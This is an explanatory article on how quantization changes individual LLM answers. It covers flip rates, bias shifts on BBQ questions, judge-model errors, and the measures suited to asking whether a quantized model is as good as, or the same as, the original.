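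Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed. However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies updates such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and finds that low confidence explains only some of the correct answers lost, and fewer on harder tasks.

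Hua and colleagues measured how biased answers shifted for different groups, using BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "can't be determined". The largest shifts were an 18.6-point rise in biased answers about men and a 14.1-point fall in biased answers about short people. The paper's introduction attributes both to the same model, but the first comes from a 4-bit Qwen 2.5 0.5B and the second from a 4-bit Qwen 2.5 14B.

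| Quantized versions included | Biased answers about men | Biased answers about short people |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +7 points | −10.3 points |
| Largest single shift | +18.6 points | −14.1 points |

The middle row is the better evidence because it shows opposite shifts within one model, averaged over its quantized versions. Picking the largest shifts from 50 versions and many groups is bound to turn up some extreme values by chance.

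The 21% figure may also be unreliable because a second language model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the written responses were biased. On some datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

Quantization can also damage one kind of behaviour while a general measure hardly changes. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports that storing Mistral 7B's KV cache in fewer bits eliminated 15.2% of the model's refusals, although perplexity rose by only 3%. A distance measure such as KL divergence could also miss this damage if it were computed on Wikipedia text, which contains few requests that a model would refuse.

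### Uses that need the same answers

Sometimes a changed answer is a problem even if it is just as good as the original. Felicio gives regression tests and cached outputs as examples. A regression test compares a system's new output with a stored copy and may fail on any difference. A service with a cache reuses saved answers when a question is repeated. If the service switches to a quantized model, some users will get saved answers from the original model and others will get new ones, which may differ.

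People also adapt to how a model behaves. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (*MUSCLE*, 2024) studied updates from one model version to the next and argued that unexpected changes disrupt users' sense of what the model can do, even when both versions give wrong answers. Someone who knows that a model always leaves the postcode out of an address can add it by hand, but won't expect the new version to omit the street instead.

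*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as losses divided by N, or V × (1 − f) / N in the notation above. Echterhoff and colleagues extend this measure to also count cases in which one wrong answer replaces another. An update can score well on accuracy and badly on both rates, because gains don't cancel losses in them.

Exact agreement is much harder to achieve than equal quality. Helcig and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B write 15 responses, then checked which token their 5.7-bit version ranked first at each position. Its top choice matched the original's token for 98.1% of the 6,531 tokens. The rest were small differences in wording or punctuation, with no factual errors. But if such differences occurred independently, the quantized model would reproduce a 200-token response exactly only about 2% of the time, so it would fail most exact-match tests without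 being any worse.

The original model can also fail a test that limits the number of changed answers, because some of its answers change with the software and hardware. A sensible limit for a quantized model therefore allows at least as many changes as occur between runs of the original on the systems being used.

### Which measure answers which question

"Is it as good?" and "is it the same?" are separate questions, and they need different measures:

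| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the quantized model as good on this task? | Accuracy change with a confidence interval |
| Is it as good for each group or type of task? | Accuracy or bias change for each one separately |
| Does it give the same answers? | Share of changed answers, including wrong to wrong |
| Does it choose the same tokens? | Share of changed decisions, or total variation if only published figures are available |
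| Is it badly damaged? | KL divergence or perplexity |

A quantized model's drop in accuracy can't exceed the share of answers it changes. A version that flips 0.3% of the answers loses at most 0.3 percentage points on that test. Helcig and colleagues also found that all the models in their noise experiments kept their accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

The value of matching the original model depends on how good that model is. An exact copy of a biased model is just as biased. When a quantized model is judged by how closely it matches the original, changing a wrong answer to a right one counts against it.

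For someone choosing a file to download, Nikolić and colleagues recommend using KL divergence to discard damaged versions, then testing the rest on the intended task. If the scores are too close to separate, as they are for most of the 17 near-baseline Qwen versions, memory use and speed are better reasons to choose a version than a slightly lower KL divergence.
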